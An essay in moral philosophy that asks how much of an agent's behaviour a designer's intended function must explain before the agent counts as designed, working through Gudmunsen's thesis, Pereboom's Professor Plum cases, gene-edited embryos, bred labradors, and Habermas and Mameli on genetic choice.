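# How Much of an Agent's Behaviour a Designer Must Explain Before the Agent Counts as Designed

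## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers who write about free will often discuss people whose motives someone else has implanted, whether by hypnosis, brainwashing or some imagined surgery. Many judge that such people are not responsible for what they then do, because they do not govern themselves. Some extend this judgment to agents whose whole character someone else created. But such influence comes in degrees. Suppose that scientists alter a newborn's brain so that she will reason selfishly some of the time. She grows up, holds down a job, keeps most of her promises, and occasionally puts herself first where she otherwise would not have. Is she a designed agent, someone whose conduct in general goes back to the scientists' plan, or an ordinary person with an implanted tendency?

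If the scientists have taken away her self-government altogether, nobody can properly blame or praise her for anything, but if they have taken it away only in the actions her selfishness determines, she is as responsible as anyone else for most of what she does. In a footnote to a case much like hers, Gudmunsen (2023) allows that it may be an open question whether such a disposition explains enough of a person's actions to make him a designed agent, but the footnote's source, the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, contains no measure of "enough".

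### Autonomy and responsibility

In this debate, autonomy means the kind of self-government an agent needs to be morally responsible. Engineers use the word in a much weaker sense, in which a car is autonomous if it drives without anyone's direct control. But as Gudmunsen points out, such a car does not choose its destination or adopt the rules of the road of its own accord, and nobody expects to hold it responsible.

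Philosophers usually hold that an agent is responsible for an action only if the agent controls it and is aware of what it involves. Autonomy belongs with the control condition. In thought experiments about manipulation, philosophers generally stipulate that the victim knows well enough what she is doing, so if something excuses her, it must be a lack of control.

Some writers speak of "freedom" or "guidance control" where others speak of "autonomy", and the differences seldom matter, but one does matter here. According to De Marco and Cyr in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, John Martin Fischer thinks that manipulated people make us uneasy because they lack autonomy, and that people can be responsible without autonomy. He must then mean something more demanding by "autonomy" than the self-government that responsibility needs. A reader who follows him could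 deny that the altered child is autonomous and still blame her.

An agent can also be responsible for something because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control at the wheel and still be to blame for the crash, because she freely chose to drink and then drive. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, calls this derivative responsibility and contrasts it with direct responsibility, which does not depend on any earlier free act. The argument about manipulated agents concerns direct responsibility. The altered child never chose the alteration, so she made no earlier choice from which her responsibility could derive.

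### Determinism and the manipulation argument

Determinism is the thesis that, given the past and the laws of nature, only one future is possible. Incompatibilists hold that nobody is free or responsible if determinism is true, while compatibilists hold that people can still be both. McKenna adds that compatibilism should make it credible that psychologically healthy adults are responsible for much of what they do, not just that one responsible agent could exist in one deterministic world.

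Manipulated agents came into this dispute largely as a weapon against compatibilism. In a manipulation case, another agent causes someone's motives or decisions while the usual capacities for responsible action stay in place. The victim deliberates, responds to reasons, and may wholeheartedly endorse the desire that moves her. When the intervention comes at or before the start of the victim's life, it is a design case, and the altered child is an example. With such a case in hand, the incompatibilist argues as follows:

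1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the action.
2. Nothing that bears on responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not responsible for their actions.

McKenna's names for the two main compatibilist replies are still used. A hard-line reply denies the first premise by holding that the manipulated agent is responsible. It is hard because most people's first reaction to the cases is that she is not. A soft-line reply grants that she is not responsible, but denies the second premise by pointing to some difference between her and the rest of us.

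Nobody has to give the same reply to every case. De Marco and Cyr note that philosophers who take a soft line on some cases often take a hard line on others. They also report what some regard as the main worry about soft-line replies, that the incompatibilist can always rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever condition the compatibilist says is missing. Design cases already raise this problem for the popular proposal that manipulation excuses people because it bypasses their capacities for thinking critically about their values. Someone whose designer finished work before her birth had no such capacities to bypass.

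The question of how much a designer must explain matters mainly to soft-liners, who want to excuse some people because of what others did to them without excusing everyone whom others have influenced. A thoroughgoing hard-liner can ignore it, since on that view the agent is no less responsible however much the designer contributed. An incompatibilist who believes that determinism is true does not need a threshold either, because they already excuse everyone.

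### Whether the past counts

The soft line usually rests on a view about how an agent's history affects her responsibility. Nonhistorical compatibilists think that responsibility depends only on what the agent is like when she acts. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known example, holds that if a person acts on a desire that she stands behind and that fits with the rest of her psychology, it does not matter how she came by it, even if a manipulator gave her an entirely new character. Historical compatibilists add a historical condition, which requires that her values have, or lack, a certain kind of past.

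The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* explains the contrast by comparing two sorts of property. An object's weight does not depend on how the object came to have it. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, however much it looks like one. The parties disagree about whether responsibility is more like weight or like sunburn.

Historical conditions can be positive or negative. Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive one. Roughly, the agent must have come to see herself as a fair target of praise and blame, and so taken responsibility for how she makes decisions. Alfred Mele recommends a negative one to compatibilists. He proposes that the agent needs no particular upbringing but must not have acquired the values behind her action in a way that bypassed her ability to assess them. This applies at least to unsheddable values, which she is practically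 unable to give up or weaken.

Gudmunsen observes that anyone who thinks design as such can remove autonomy has to side with the historical camp. If two agents function identically but only one was designed, then either both are autonomous or neither is, unless their histories matter.

A real case, as well as imaginary brain surgery, bears on whether an agent's history affects moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1987 essay by Gary Watson about Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys and showed appalling callousness afterwards. Watson then describes Harris's earlier life, which was almost nothing but abuse, cruelty and detention, but does not suggest that it left him incapable of responsible action. Readers who learn of this history still tend to become ambivalent about blaming him, which is some evidence that history affects our judgments of responsibility.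 It may not affect responsibility itself. A nonhistorical compatibilist can answer that Harris's past matters only if it damaged some capacity that he still lacked when he killed.

### Local and global

The threshold question needs the distinction between global and local manipulation, which comes from McKenna (2004), *Responsibility and Globally Manipulated Agents*. As McKenna restates it in 2012, an agent is globally manipulated when someone alters or fixes a large share of her psychological states or characteristics, and only locally manipulated when someone causes her to acquire, say, one particular belief or desire. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, gives a clear example of local manipulation. Larry goes on stage at a hypnotist's show, hoping to lose his fear of clowns. The hypnotist knows that Larry will visit a bank the next day,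 so he implants the few psychological states that will lead Larry to rob it and leaves the rest of him unchanged.

Gudmunsen adopts the distinction between local and global cases but counts actions, whereas McKenna counts states of mind. For Gudmunsen, an agent who loses autonomy locally loses it for a small proportion of actions and may still be responsible in general, while an agent who loses it globally loses it for a large proportion and is not responsible. The two counts can give different results. One implanted desire, perhaps a craving for approval, might govern most of what a person does if it is strong enough and bears on everything, even though the manipulator changed very little in her. Gudmunsen also includes the loss of responsibility in the description of global cases, whereas McKenna treats it as a live possibility that globally manipulated people are responsible, and much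 of his paper defends those who think so.

It therefore helps to reserve "global manipulation" for McKenna's notion and "global loss of autonomy" for Gudmunsen's. The scientists gave the child a single disposition, so their intervention looks local in McKenna's sense. Whether it causes a global loss of autonomy in Gudmunsen's sense depends on how often that disposition determines what the child does.

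### What it is to design something

Gudmunsen defines designing as intentionally creating or modifying a physical material so that the resulting system has a function. Someone who scratches his back with a stick has designed nothing, but if he fixes a rough sponge to the end for the same purpose, he has designed a backscratcher. Some philosophers of technology would count the bare stick too, since its user selected it for a purpose, but Gudmunsen requires at least some modification. The function can be broad, as when someone designs a material to be strong, and the attempt can fail, as with a bridge that cannot bear its load. Even if people use the thing in ways its designer never intended, the function that matters is the one the designer meant it to have.

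The word "intentionally" excludes evolution as a designer. Biologists and lay people explain a frog's long tongue by its function, which is to catch flies, and they explain hearts and eyes the same way. Gudmunsen calls this teleological design, meaning that a thing can be understood by its function even though no agent gave it that function. Evolution is a force or a law and performs no actions, so it cannot design anything intentionally. If teleological design removed autonomy, no human would be autonomous, and the claim that design threatens autonomy would be hopeless.

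So far the definition would count even very small changes to an agent as design. Gudmunsen therefore requires a designer of agents to confer either the agent's only function or one that is "reasonably explanatorily effective", meaning that it explains a reasonable amount of how the agent behaves. An agent counts as designed if it passes this test and as tampered with if it fails. The threshold therefore depends on how much explanation is reasonable.

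Gudmunsen considers counting any purposeful modification as design, however slight. This would remove the threshold from the definition of design, but the claim about responsibility would then need one. Design would plainly not always remove responsibility, so the claim worth debating would be that it does so when the function it confers explains a reasonable amount of the agent's behaviour.

### Causes that guarantee their effects

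When we say that a designer "determined" what an agent did, we could mean any of several causal relations. A sufficient cause guarantees its effect by itself. A cause that is sufficient in the circumstances guarantees its effect only together with the other conditions present and the laws of nature. A necessary cause is one without which the effect would not have happened.

Suppose a candle is burning beside a closed window on a windy night. Dropping it into a bucket of water would put it out regardless of the window or the weather. That is about as close to a sufficient cause as everyday life comes, though it still depends on the laws of nature. Now suppose someone opens the window instead, and the draught puts out the flame. Opening the window guaranteed this only because of the wind, so it was sufficient in the circumstances. It was also necessary, provided that nothing else was about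 to put the candle out. If a child had been about to blow it out at that moment, the flame would have gone out even with the window shut, so opening the window would have been sufficient in the circumstances but not necessary.

A designer who acts at the start of an agent's life is usually in the same position as the person at the window. If the designer makes the agent selfish, that selfishness leads to a theft only if, years later, there is something to steal and nobody is looking.

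In a deterministic world, it is also fairly easy for an event to be sufficient in the circumstances. Given everything else that happened, any earlier event that was necessary for an outcome guarantees it. By that standard, the meeting of a woman's parents guarantees everything she ever does. Anyone who thinks that a designer's contribution threatens her autonomy, but that her parents' meeting does not, needs to identify another difference between the two.

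### Fixing an act and explaining a life

Whether an intervention fixes a particular act is a separate question from whether it explains much of what the agent does, and an intervention can do either without the other. It fixes an act if it is sufficient for that act in the circumstances. Fixing is all or nothing, while explaining comes in degrees and has to be judged across the agent's conduct. The two are easy to confuse because a designer who wants one act will often bring it about through a standing disposition, which makes it tempting to treat the planned act as the agent's function and the agent as designed.

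| Intervention | Does it fix a particular act? | Does it explain much of what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypnotist in Matheson gives Larry the motives for one bank robbery | Yes | No |
| Scientists give a child a lifelong curiosity that tilts most of her choices and guarantees none | No | Yes |
| Scientists make a child selfish in nearly every decision, including a decision to steal at thirty | Yes | Yes |
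| Scientists give a child a faint liking for sweet tea, which never settles what she drinks | No | No |

The example of the curious child requires a world that is not strictly deterministic. Under strict determinism, with everything else held fixed, her curiosity would determine every choice she would not have made without it. Asking if the designer fixed an act is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is designed, since in a deterministic world the answer will so often be yes. The child who sometimes reasons selfishly might belong with Larry or with the child who is selfish in nearly every decision, because her description omits how often selfishness determines her choices and what she would have done without it.

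## Edited embryos and bred dogs: when a modification makes a designed agent

Gudmunsen imagines altering one gene in a human zygote, the single cell from which a person develops, so that the person will resist cancer. He then declares, "I have designed this human to be cancer resistant!" The description seems fair, since he has deliberately modified something physical to give it a useful quality. But the person who grows up is obviously responsible for how she treats her colleagues and whether she pays her debts. Any loss of autonomy from the edit is local, and Gudmunsen thinks there may be none.

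Gudmunsen concludes that a person whose embryo was edited to resist cancer is not designed, so her case does not show that some designed agents are plainly responsible. The edit has not really given her a function, because a designer has to give an agent a function that helps explain what the agent does, and her resistance to cancer explains almost nothing she does. To understand her in terms of functions, we would still look to the ones evolution gave human beings.

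Gudmunsen takes the idea from the way artefacts change their functions. Doctors first used semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, for diabetes, and now often use it for obesity. On his view, an artefact acquires a new function only when the new use explains a reasonable amount of what people do with it. Propping a door open with a dictionary for an afternoon does not turn the dictionary into a doorstop. Likewise, altering an embryo confers a function only if that function explains much of how the resulting person behaves.

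This also makes sense of the two options in his rule, which requires a designer to confer either the agent's only function or an explanatorily effective one. People who build an agent from nothing, such as the makers of artificial systems, confer the only function it has. A human embryo already has functions in the evolutionary sense, so it is fair to ask how much the designer's addition explains compared with those functions.

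### How much explanation is reasonable

Gudmunsen gives no figure, which is reasonable, but his wording varies. He sometimes says the function must explain "a reasonable amount" of an agent's behaviour and sometimes "much" of it, and he says that dogs' design explains "most" of what they do. The differences matter because a third of someone's decisions might be a reasonable amount without being most of them.

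A function can also explain many actions weakly or a few completely. Suppose one child's implanted selfishness settles one decision in ten and has no bearing on the rest, while another's implanted curiosity slightly affects nearly every decision. Gudmunsen seems to want both breadth and strength, but he does not say to what extent more of one can make up for less of the other.

His verdict on the cancer-resistant person also suggests a comparative test, since he says that the evolutionary account of her function is still the effective one. Perhaps an agent is designed only if the function its designer gave it explains more of its behaviour than evolution does. This test is stricter than requiring that function to explain a reasonable amount, and it is hard to apply because explanations overlap. When a labrador brings back a ball for a biscuit, its evolved appetite and its bred love of fetching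 both explain what it does.

The answer also depends on what behaviour we want to explain. Gudmunsen refers to the person's "behaviour and functioning", and a gene that protects against cancer might be active in her tissues all day. The edit may explain a good deal if the workings of her body count, but very little if only her actions do. Since the threshold is supposed to bear on responsibility, it should be about actions, as Gudmunsen's own account of global loss is.

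Counting only actions still leaves a difficulty. Suppose that without the edit she would have died of cancer at forty-five. Everything she does after that age depends on the edit, but at seventy she is as responsible as anyone else. The edit explains why she is alive to act, but not why she does one thing rather than another. A usable threshold has to ignore explanations of why an agent is alive, because otherwise anyone saved by medical treatment would count as a designed agent.

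Edits to the body can still matter. If a scientist had made her seven feet tall, her height might explain why she took up basketball, where she lived and whom she met, although nobody had altered her mind.

### Dogs

Gudmunsen's borderline case is the domestic dog. He thinks people designed dogs through long selective breeding, and that this design is a reasonable explanation of most of their behaviour. Taken literally, that is doubtful, because dogs eat, sleep, scratch and look for mates much as wolves do, and breeders did not have to produce these behaviours. Breeding is better at explaining how dogs differ from wolves and how breeds differ from one another, such as why a labrador carries a duck back instead of eating it.

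Whether an agent meets the threshold also depends on how broadly we describe its function. Most labradors spend little of their lives retrieving shot birds and nearly all of them living usefully and agreeably with people, but a function as vague as the latter explains little about any particular thing the dog does. Gudmunsen allows functions to be broad, so one could make almost any case meet the threshold by describing the function more loosely. The obvious remedy is to go by what the designers intended, but that is hard to establish for many generations of breeders.

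Breeding also doesn't clearly meet his requirement that designers modify or create something. A breeder mostly chooses which animals will mate, which is more like picking up a suitable stick than fixing a sponge to it. Perhaps producing the litter counts as creating something. But then people who choose a partner with future children in mind, and go on to have those children, would meet the requirement too. If their children are not designed, it must be because the parents' purposes explain too little of what the children do.

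Labradors had already appeared in a related debate. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) points out that retrievers take joy in fetching because selection gave it to them. He argues that we do not wrong a retriever by having it fetch, and that if anything we would wrong it by stopping it. He thinks the same might hold for a much more intelligent dog with the same desires. Humans would find its life unfulfilling, but only because they have no inborn desire to fetch.

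In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen takes Steve Torrance to hold that a function someone else designed into a thing is not really the thing's own. Petersen replies that breeders deliberately designed labradors to enjoy fetching, but anyone who spends time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch. Our hunger is also hardwired, and we did not choose it.

Bred dogs such as labradors give us good reason to think that a designed desire can belong to the animal that has it. They are much weaker evidence about the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because nobody holds labradors responsible for what they do.

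Petersen has a different argument about people. He imagines "enhanced" people engineered to be immune to common diseases, indifferent to tobacco, or unusually fond of mathematics. Suppose natural selection one day produced a human with exactly these traits, and a machine could build a molecular duplicate of that human today. Petersen finds it very odd to say that the evolved human would be free and the duplicate would not.

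A historical compatibilist can accept the oddness, just as we can accept that only one of two identical burns is a sunburn. But historical compatibilists still need to explain why the duplicate's origin matters. Saying that the designer explains a lot about the duplicate is not enough, because natural selection explains just as much about the evolved human.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that we would impair the autonomy of sophisticated artificial agents by creating them to want nothing except to serve us. Bales considers the objection that, if this is right, it was also wrong to breed labradors, and replies that labradors have plenty of desires that don't depend on what people want. Even when it comes to fetching, they often want to fetch more than anyone wants things fetched. They are also much less cognitively sophisticated than we are, so respecting their kind of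 agency plausibly requires something quite different.

Gudmunsen and Bales measure different things, which is why they may seem to disagree about how far people have shaped these animals. Gudmunsen asks how much of the dog's behaviour the breeders' purposes explain, and Bales asks whether the dog has desires independent of human wishes. A dog bred to fetch might do so all day and still want many things no breeder cared about.

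Bales also doubts that design by itself impairs autonomy, and says he would not think himself less autonomous if a creator god had designed him. He suspects that a designed being can be autonomous if its designer chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom in how it pursues them. If he is right, a measure of how much the designer explains omits whether the designer cared about the creature's good, since two designers might explain equally much of what their creatures do even if only one of them cared.

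### Global by definition

Gudmunsen infers from his rule that if design undermines autonomy at all, it does so globally. This is largely true by definition. If a modification affects only a few actions, he does not count it as design, so it cannot be an example of design with merely local effects. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it leaves open how such a modification affects the person's responsibility for those few actions.

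Even if we accept the definition, the inference has gaps. A designer's function might explain much of what someone does but threaten her autonomy only where it leaves her no alternative. The child with the implanted curiosity could be an example. Her curiosity has some influence on nearly everything she does, but it might determine only a few of her decisions. She would then be a designed agent who lacks autonomy, at most, in those decisions.

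Failed designs raise the opposite problem for Gudmunsen's rule. Suppose someone creates an agent from scratch to guard a house, but it ignores burglars and spends its time watching birds. Under the first half of the rule, the agent is designed because guarding is its only function, even though guarding explains hardly anything it does. If design threatens autonomy by explaining behaviour, this agent's design poses little threat to its autonomy.

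Readers who would rather call the cancer-resistant person designed can use Gudmunsen's fallback, which moves the threshold out of the definition and into the claim about responsibility. (He goes on to argue that designed agents can be autonomous, so he is not defending that claim in either version.)

The fallback puts the question more clearly. Even if our use of the word "designed" settles whether she is a designed agent, it cannot settle whether she is to blame for anything. Anyone who puts the threshold there needs a reason why explaining much of a person's behaviour should excuse her when explaining a little does not.

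### Why a partial influence might be enough

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) objects to genetic choices that would fall well short of Gudmunsen's threshold. His target is "liberal eugenics", the practice of letting parents select their children's genetic traits according to their own preferences. He worries about what happens when a child learns that their parents made such a choice, and he warns readers that he is not assuming genes fix conduct.

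Suppose parents choose genes that favour musical talent. If their daughter grows up to love music and makes their hopes her own, Habermas thinks she need not feel any more alienated than someone who follows a family trade. But she may want a quite different life, and the parents cannot be sure in advance that she won't.

Ordinary parents also push their children towards music, but they do it by talking to them, so the child can argue, and as an adult she can think critically about her upbringing and free herself from it. The edited daughter cannot argue with her genetic programme, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". She is left with her parents' intention, which she rejects and cannot undo, and she may no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her life. She can also never trade places with her parents and design them, and Habermas thinks this asymmetry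 is incompatible with how free and equal people should relate to one another.

In a postscript replying to critics, Habermas describes the designer as a co-author of the other person's life. A co-author need not have written most of the book, which is why partial influence can be enough for him. But he also requires that the parents' choice actually reduce the range of lives open to the child. Critics such as Dieter Birnbacher answered that nobody, looking back, would have refused more general abilities. Habermas responds that parents cannot know what will benefit their child. A person who can't forget anything may find her memory a curse, and high intelligence may attract envy. These examples show that the parents are taking a risk with someone else's life, but not that they have reduced the range of lives open to the child.

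Habermas would accept the cancer edit. Someone who prevents a disease can presume that the future patient would consent, and he thinks even strengthening the immune system is compatible with the aims of healing. He and Gudmunsen agree that this edit is harmless, but for unrelated reasons, so they could disagree about other cases. An edit that prevented a severe hereditary brain disease might make a difference to nearly everything the person did. Habermas could again appeal to presumed consent. To avoid counting this cure as design, Gudmunsen would have to argue that the edit only allows her ordinary human functions to operate, and that these functions, rather than the scientist's purpose, still explain her behaviour.

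The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked Habermas what would follow if the parents' choice determined who the child was. Habermas's answer almost reverses the idea of a threshold, because it leaves a person better placed to object to a smaller modification than to a larger one. Someone with one altered trait can think of herself as the same person without the alteration, so she can object to it. Someone whose designer determined her whole biological identity has no earlier self to speak for, so she could not criticise what the designer did, though other people still could.

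None of this shows that the musical daughter is less responsible for what she does. Habermas mostly describes a harm to how she understands herself, and he accepts that the practice does not directly interfere with the freedom she is entitled to. He concedes that she might learn the truth and say "so what?" The harm also depends on her finding out, although he thinks that keeping the secret would only add deception to the programming. It would be strange if merely learning the truth made her less responsible. She may have a serious complaint against her parents and still be to blame for what she does wrong.

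### Genetic choices and upbringing

Mameli (2007), in *Reproductive cloning, genetic engineering and the autonomy of the child*, considers two arguments that genetic engineering undermines the child's autonomy, and finds neither good enough to justify a ban. The first comes from Habermas, and Mameli thinks many passages in Habermas's book suggest that people whose parents chose their genes really are less responsible, not just that they would think so.

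Nobody is fully responsible for the psychological makeup they have when they first become able to reflect on it, so lacking that responsibility cannot be what sets engineered people apart. The difference would have to be that someone else intended their makeup. But parents constantly try to give their children particular traits, and often succeed. A child may become altruistic partly because her parents wanted her to be. If another person's intention were enough to reduce responsibility, it would reduce almost everyone's.

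Habermas answers that we can revise the effects of our upbringing but not those of our genes. Mameli replies that biologists and psychologists have found many irreversible effects of early environments and many reversible effects of genes, and that there is no general asymmetry between them. Habermas partly anticipated this when he discussed parents who drill a gifted child in tennis before she is old enough to refuse. He says that if such training is irreversible, it deserves the same criticism as the edit. That criticism of the parents may be fair, but it does not support the claim about responsibility, because we do not excuse former tennis prodigies for what they do as adults.

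Even if engineered people were no less responsible for their actions, they might believe they were. Mameli thinks they would have every incentive not to believe this, because people who disclaim responsibility also give up full participation in society. We could also teach children early that a trait can result from their parents' choices without making them lesser moral agents. Mameli had no engineered adults on whom to test his prediction, but neither did Habermas, who has the burden of showing that engineering people would do harm.

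The other argument appeals to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the child's right to an open future. Feinberg was writing about Amish parents in Wisconsin who won permission to take their children out of school at fourteen, two years early. He thought a request to cut four or six years would have been illegitimate, because it would have left the children fit for almost nothing but Amish life. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors extend the idea to genes. They argue that it would be wrong to make a child fit to be a pianist and unfit for any other available career, since parents must leave her a "reasonable array" of life plans.

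Mameli accepts that there is such a limit, but he thinks it should be the same for genes and upbringing, and that it is probably quite low. Poor parents usually give their children fewer options than rich parents do, and we do not say that they violate their children's rights by raising them. Many genetic choices, such as those for higher intelligence, would give the child more options. He admits that parents could misuse the technology by closing off nearly every plan or by damaging the child's ability to choose at all, but they can already do both by other means.

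Like Gudmunsen, the defenders of an open future set a threshold with the word "reasonable", and Mameli leaves its exact position unsettled. But they measure the options the child still has, not how much of her behaviour her designer explains. The child with the implanted curiosity may have every career open to her, even though the scientists explain much of what she does in any of them. The engineered pianist has only one career, and her parents explain why she has it. That doesn't explain whether she keeps her promises or cheats the other musicians, which is what we would praise or blame her for.

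## Plum: a selfish disposition programmed at birth

The child whom scientists alter so that she sometimes reasons selfishly has a well-known counterpart in the literature on free will, Professor Plum. He is a character in an argument by the American philosopher Derk Pereboom, who gave it its standard form in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). In one version, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, and years later he murders Ms White. Gudmunsen's footnote about what might be an open question concerns this version of Plum.

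### The four cases

Pereboom wants to show that nobody deserves blame for an action if factors beyond their control causally determined it. He is talking about blame that someone deserves simply for knowingly doing wrong, regardless of whether blaming them would do any good.

In every case, Plum kills White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists usually propose. He often gives his own interests too much weight, so the killing is in character. The desire that moves him is not irresistible, and he wants it to move him. He would have decided differently if he had expected much worse consequences for himself. He also understands moral reasons, and typically acts on them when the selfish reasons against doing so are weak.

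The cases differ in how he comes to reason so selfishly about White. Caruso (2014) sets out the later versions in a summary of Pereboom's book:

1. Just before Plum begins to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and in the circumstances he later meets, this determines him to kill White.
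3. The training practices of Plum's community make him equally selfish before he is able to resist them.
4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world and turns out equally selfish.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs from the next in any relevant way, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case, which would make compatibilism false.

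In the more drastic 2001 version of Case 1, the scientists directly produced Plum's states from moment to moment. Demetriou (2010) objected in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that Plum and the scientists then seem to compete for control of his actions. If Plum wins, the scientists' efforts are harmless and he may well be responsible. If the scientists win, he cannot regulate his own behaviour, and compatibilists can excuse him without excusing everyone else. Cohen explains in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism* that Pereboom responded to such worries by reducing the manipulation to a momentary push. Matheson (2015) thinks, in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, that this change was unnecessary and weakened the argument.

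The competition for control is much harder to find in Case 2, because the scientists finished their work when Plum was a baby and are absent when he deliberates.

### Two wordings of Case 2

Pereboom also changed Case 2. In the 2001 book, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed how he weighs reasons, "with the result that" in his circumstances he is bound to kill White. In the 2014 book, Plum is just like an ordinary human being except that neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life, and the killing is "the intended consequence". Gudmunsen quotes the later wording but cites the earlier book.

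Both changes bear on whether Plum is designed. If neuroscientists created Plum, the function they gave him may be his only one, and then he is designed under Gudmunsen's rule, however little of his behaviour that function explains. One could reply that they copied a human body, along with the functions evolution gave it. If they altered an ordinary human being, he already had evolved functions, so whether he is designed depends on how much of his behaviour the added function explains. The threshold question therefore arises clearly only in the 2014 version.

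The other change concerns what the scientists wanted. In the 2001 version, they might have made Plum selfish to see how he would get on in a university department, without having heard of White. Her death would then be a by-product rather than Plum's function, since the scientists never meant it to happen. Only the later wording supports the statement that Plum's function is to kill White.

### What the programming explains

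Gudmunsen finds it plausible that the function of killing White explains much of what Plum does, because Plum's reasoning is often selfish. But that function explains only one evening of Plum's life and whatever he did to prepare for it, while a disposition to reason selfishly might explain a good deal of the rest. The scientists may have intended both, as a farmer who wants to keep foxes away from the hens might train a dog to bark at everything. Even then, Plum's selfishness might explain a reasonable amount of his behaviour, but the plan to kill White would not.

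The programming guarantees that Plum kills White only given his circumstances. If White had moved abroad, Plum might have remained a selfish professor who never hurt anyone badly. Pereboom says that in Case 1 Plum would not have killed White if the scientists had left him alone, but he does not say whether this is also true in Case 2. This matters because the Plum of Case 4 becomes just as selfish without anyone programming him. If the Plum of Case 2 would also have become that selfish without the programming, the scientists made no difference to him, and it is hard to see why he should have an excuse that the Plum of Case 4 lacks. The example is therefore a serious challenge only if the programming made him less kind than he would otherwise have been.

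Suppose that Plum, for selfish reasons, also takes the credit for a student's idea, leaves all the washing-up to his wife, and accepts a better-paid job. The programming explains the first two acts if he would have behaved better with ordinary selfishness. It explains little about the job, which most people would have taken. To avoid overstating the scientists' contribution, we should count only the selfish acts he would not have done with ordinary selfishness.

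Plum also visits a sick colleague one afternoon because he thinks he ought to and has nothing much else to do. In a sense the programming affects this decision too, since it influences how he weighs his own convenience against the colleague's needs. But his selfishness only made the visit less likely. It may explain why he doesn't visit more often, but he went out of a concern to do what he ought. In the 2014 version, he would presumably have had that concern without the scientists. In the 2001 version, they created him, so even his good deeds are easier to trace back to them.

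Pereboom's phrase "often but not always" does not specify how common each kind of act is. Plum might do one selfish thing a week that he would not otherwise have done, or ten a day, and still fit the description.

### If Plum is not designed

In note 67 of his thesis, Gudmunsen considers the case where Plum's selfishness explains too little of his behaviour for him to count as designed. Its effect on Plum must then be limited, and Gudmunsen finds it intuitive that Plum is autonomous. But Plum would still lack autonomy over killing White, and would not be responsible for it. If the selfishness does explain enough, Plum is designed, and Gudmunsen thinks Plum is neither autonomous nor responsible.

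Gudmunsen excuses Plum for the murder either way, so the threshold matters only for the rest of Plum's life, including the student's idea and the visit to his colleague.

If Plum is not designed, something other than design must remove his autonomy over the killing. The obvious answer is that the scientists' programming determined the killing. But the programming also determined that Plum would take the credit for his student's idea, which the note does not mention. Gudmunsen can't reply that the scientists intended the murder and had no thought of the student, because he argues in the same chapter that an intervention can undermine autonomy whether or not the intervening agent intends the resulting act. He imagines someone who implants an embryo in a woman because of what the child will one day do, while foreseeing that the implantation will also change what the mother values and does. He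 thinks this person manipulates the mother as well, though only as a side effect. By the same reasoning, Plum must lack autonomy over every act that the programming determined, not just the killing.

Gudmunsen does propose a condition that could excuse Plum for these acts one at a time. A person is not autonomous over an act if the act's causal source is another agent's action. The causal source is roughly the earlier factor most reliably linked to the act. Whether the scientists' action is the causal source of the murder depends on how we measure such links. But the condition does not mention design, so it can apply to Plum whether or not he is designed.

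It is then unclear what the threshold adds. Suppose Plum's selfishness settles slightly too few of his acts for him to count as designed, while a second Plum's selfishness settles just enough. Both visit a sick colleague for the same reasons. The scientists are not the causal source of either visit, so Gudmunsen's condition gives no reason to deny either man credit. Yet Gudmunsen also says that an agent who has lost autonomy globally is not responsible, which seems to deny the second Plum credit.

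Perhaps Gudmunsen means only that such an agent is not responsible for most of what he does. That would be sensible, but then calling Plum designed only indicates roughly how many of his acts have an excuse, and makes no difference to his responsibility for any particular act. If Gudmunsen means that the second Plum deserves no credit even for the visit, he needs to explain how a man's other acts can affect the credit he deserves for this one.

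### Planted and inherited selfishness

Suppose Plum has a colleague, Grey, who inherited an equally strong selfish streak from his grandmother and also commits murder because of it. Most of us would hold Grey responsible. Neither man chose to be selfish, and both could often act on moral reasons, so if Plum is not responsible, he must have some excuse that Grey lacks.

Gudmunsen answers that another agent made Plum selfish. He accepts that inherited genes may sometimes be the causal source of what people do, but he thinks only other agents' actions can undermine autonomy in this way. So, on his view, a programmed disposition can be worse for autonomy than an equally strong inherited one.

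Pereboom denies that it matters whether other agents manipulated Plum. He imagines a machine that forms by chance, without a designer, and does to Plum exactly what the neuroscientists did, and he thinks Plum would still not be responsible. Compatibilists could say that manipulation by machines excuses people too, but Pereboom regards this as an ad hoc way of getting the result they want. Matheson considers the machine pivotal to the argument. Without it, critics can say that we excuse Plum only because other people manipulated him, in which case our verdict does not carry over to Case 4, where nobody did.

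The machine example is more persuasive in Case 1 than in Case 2. If a machine suddenly made a grown man more selfish just before he committed a murder, we might well excuse him wherever the machine came from. But a chance event that alters a newborn's brain, so that he grows up selfish, is much like a genetic mutation, and we may be inclined to treat its victim just as we treat Grey.

Gudmunsen accepts that people can be autonomous even if a chance electrical field has completely changed their values, provided no agent arranged it. He compares this to moral luck. People born in Nazi Germany had bad luck, but this doesn't seem to undermine their responsibility for what they did there. He thinks it would be different if another agent had arranged their situation and so been the causal source of their actions.

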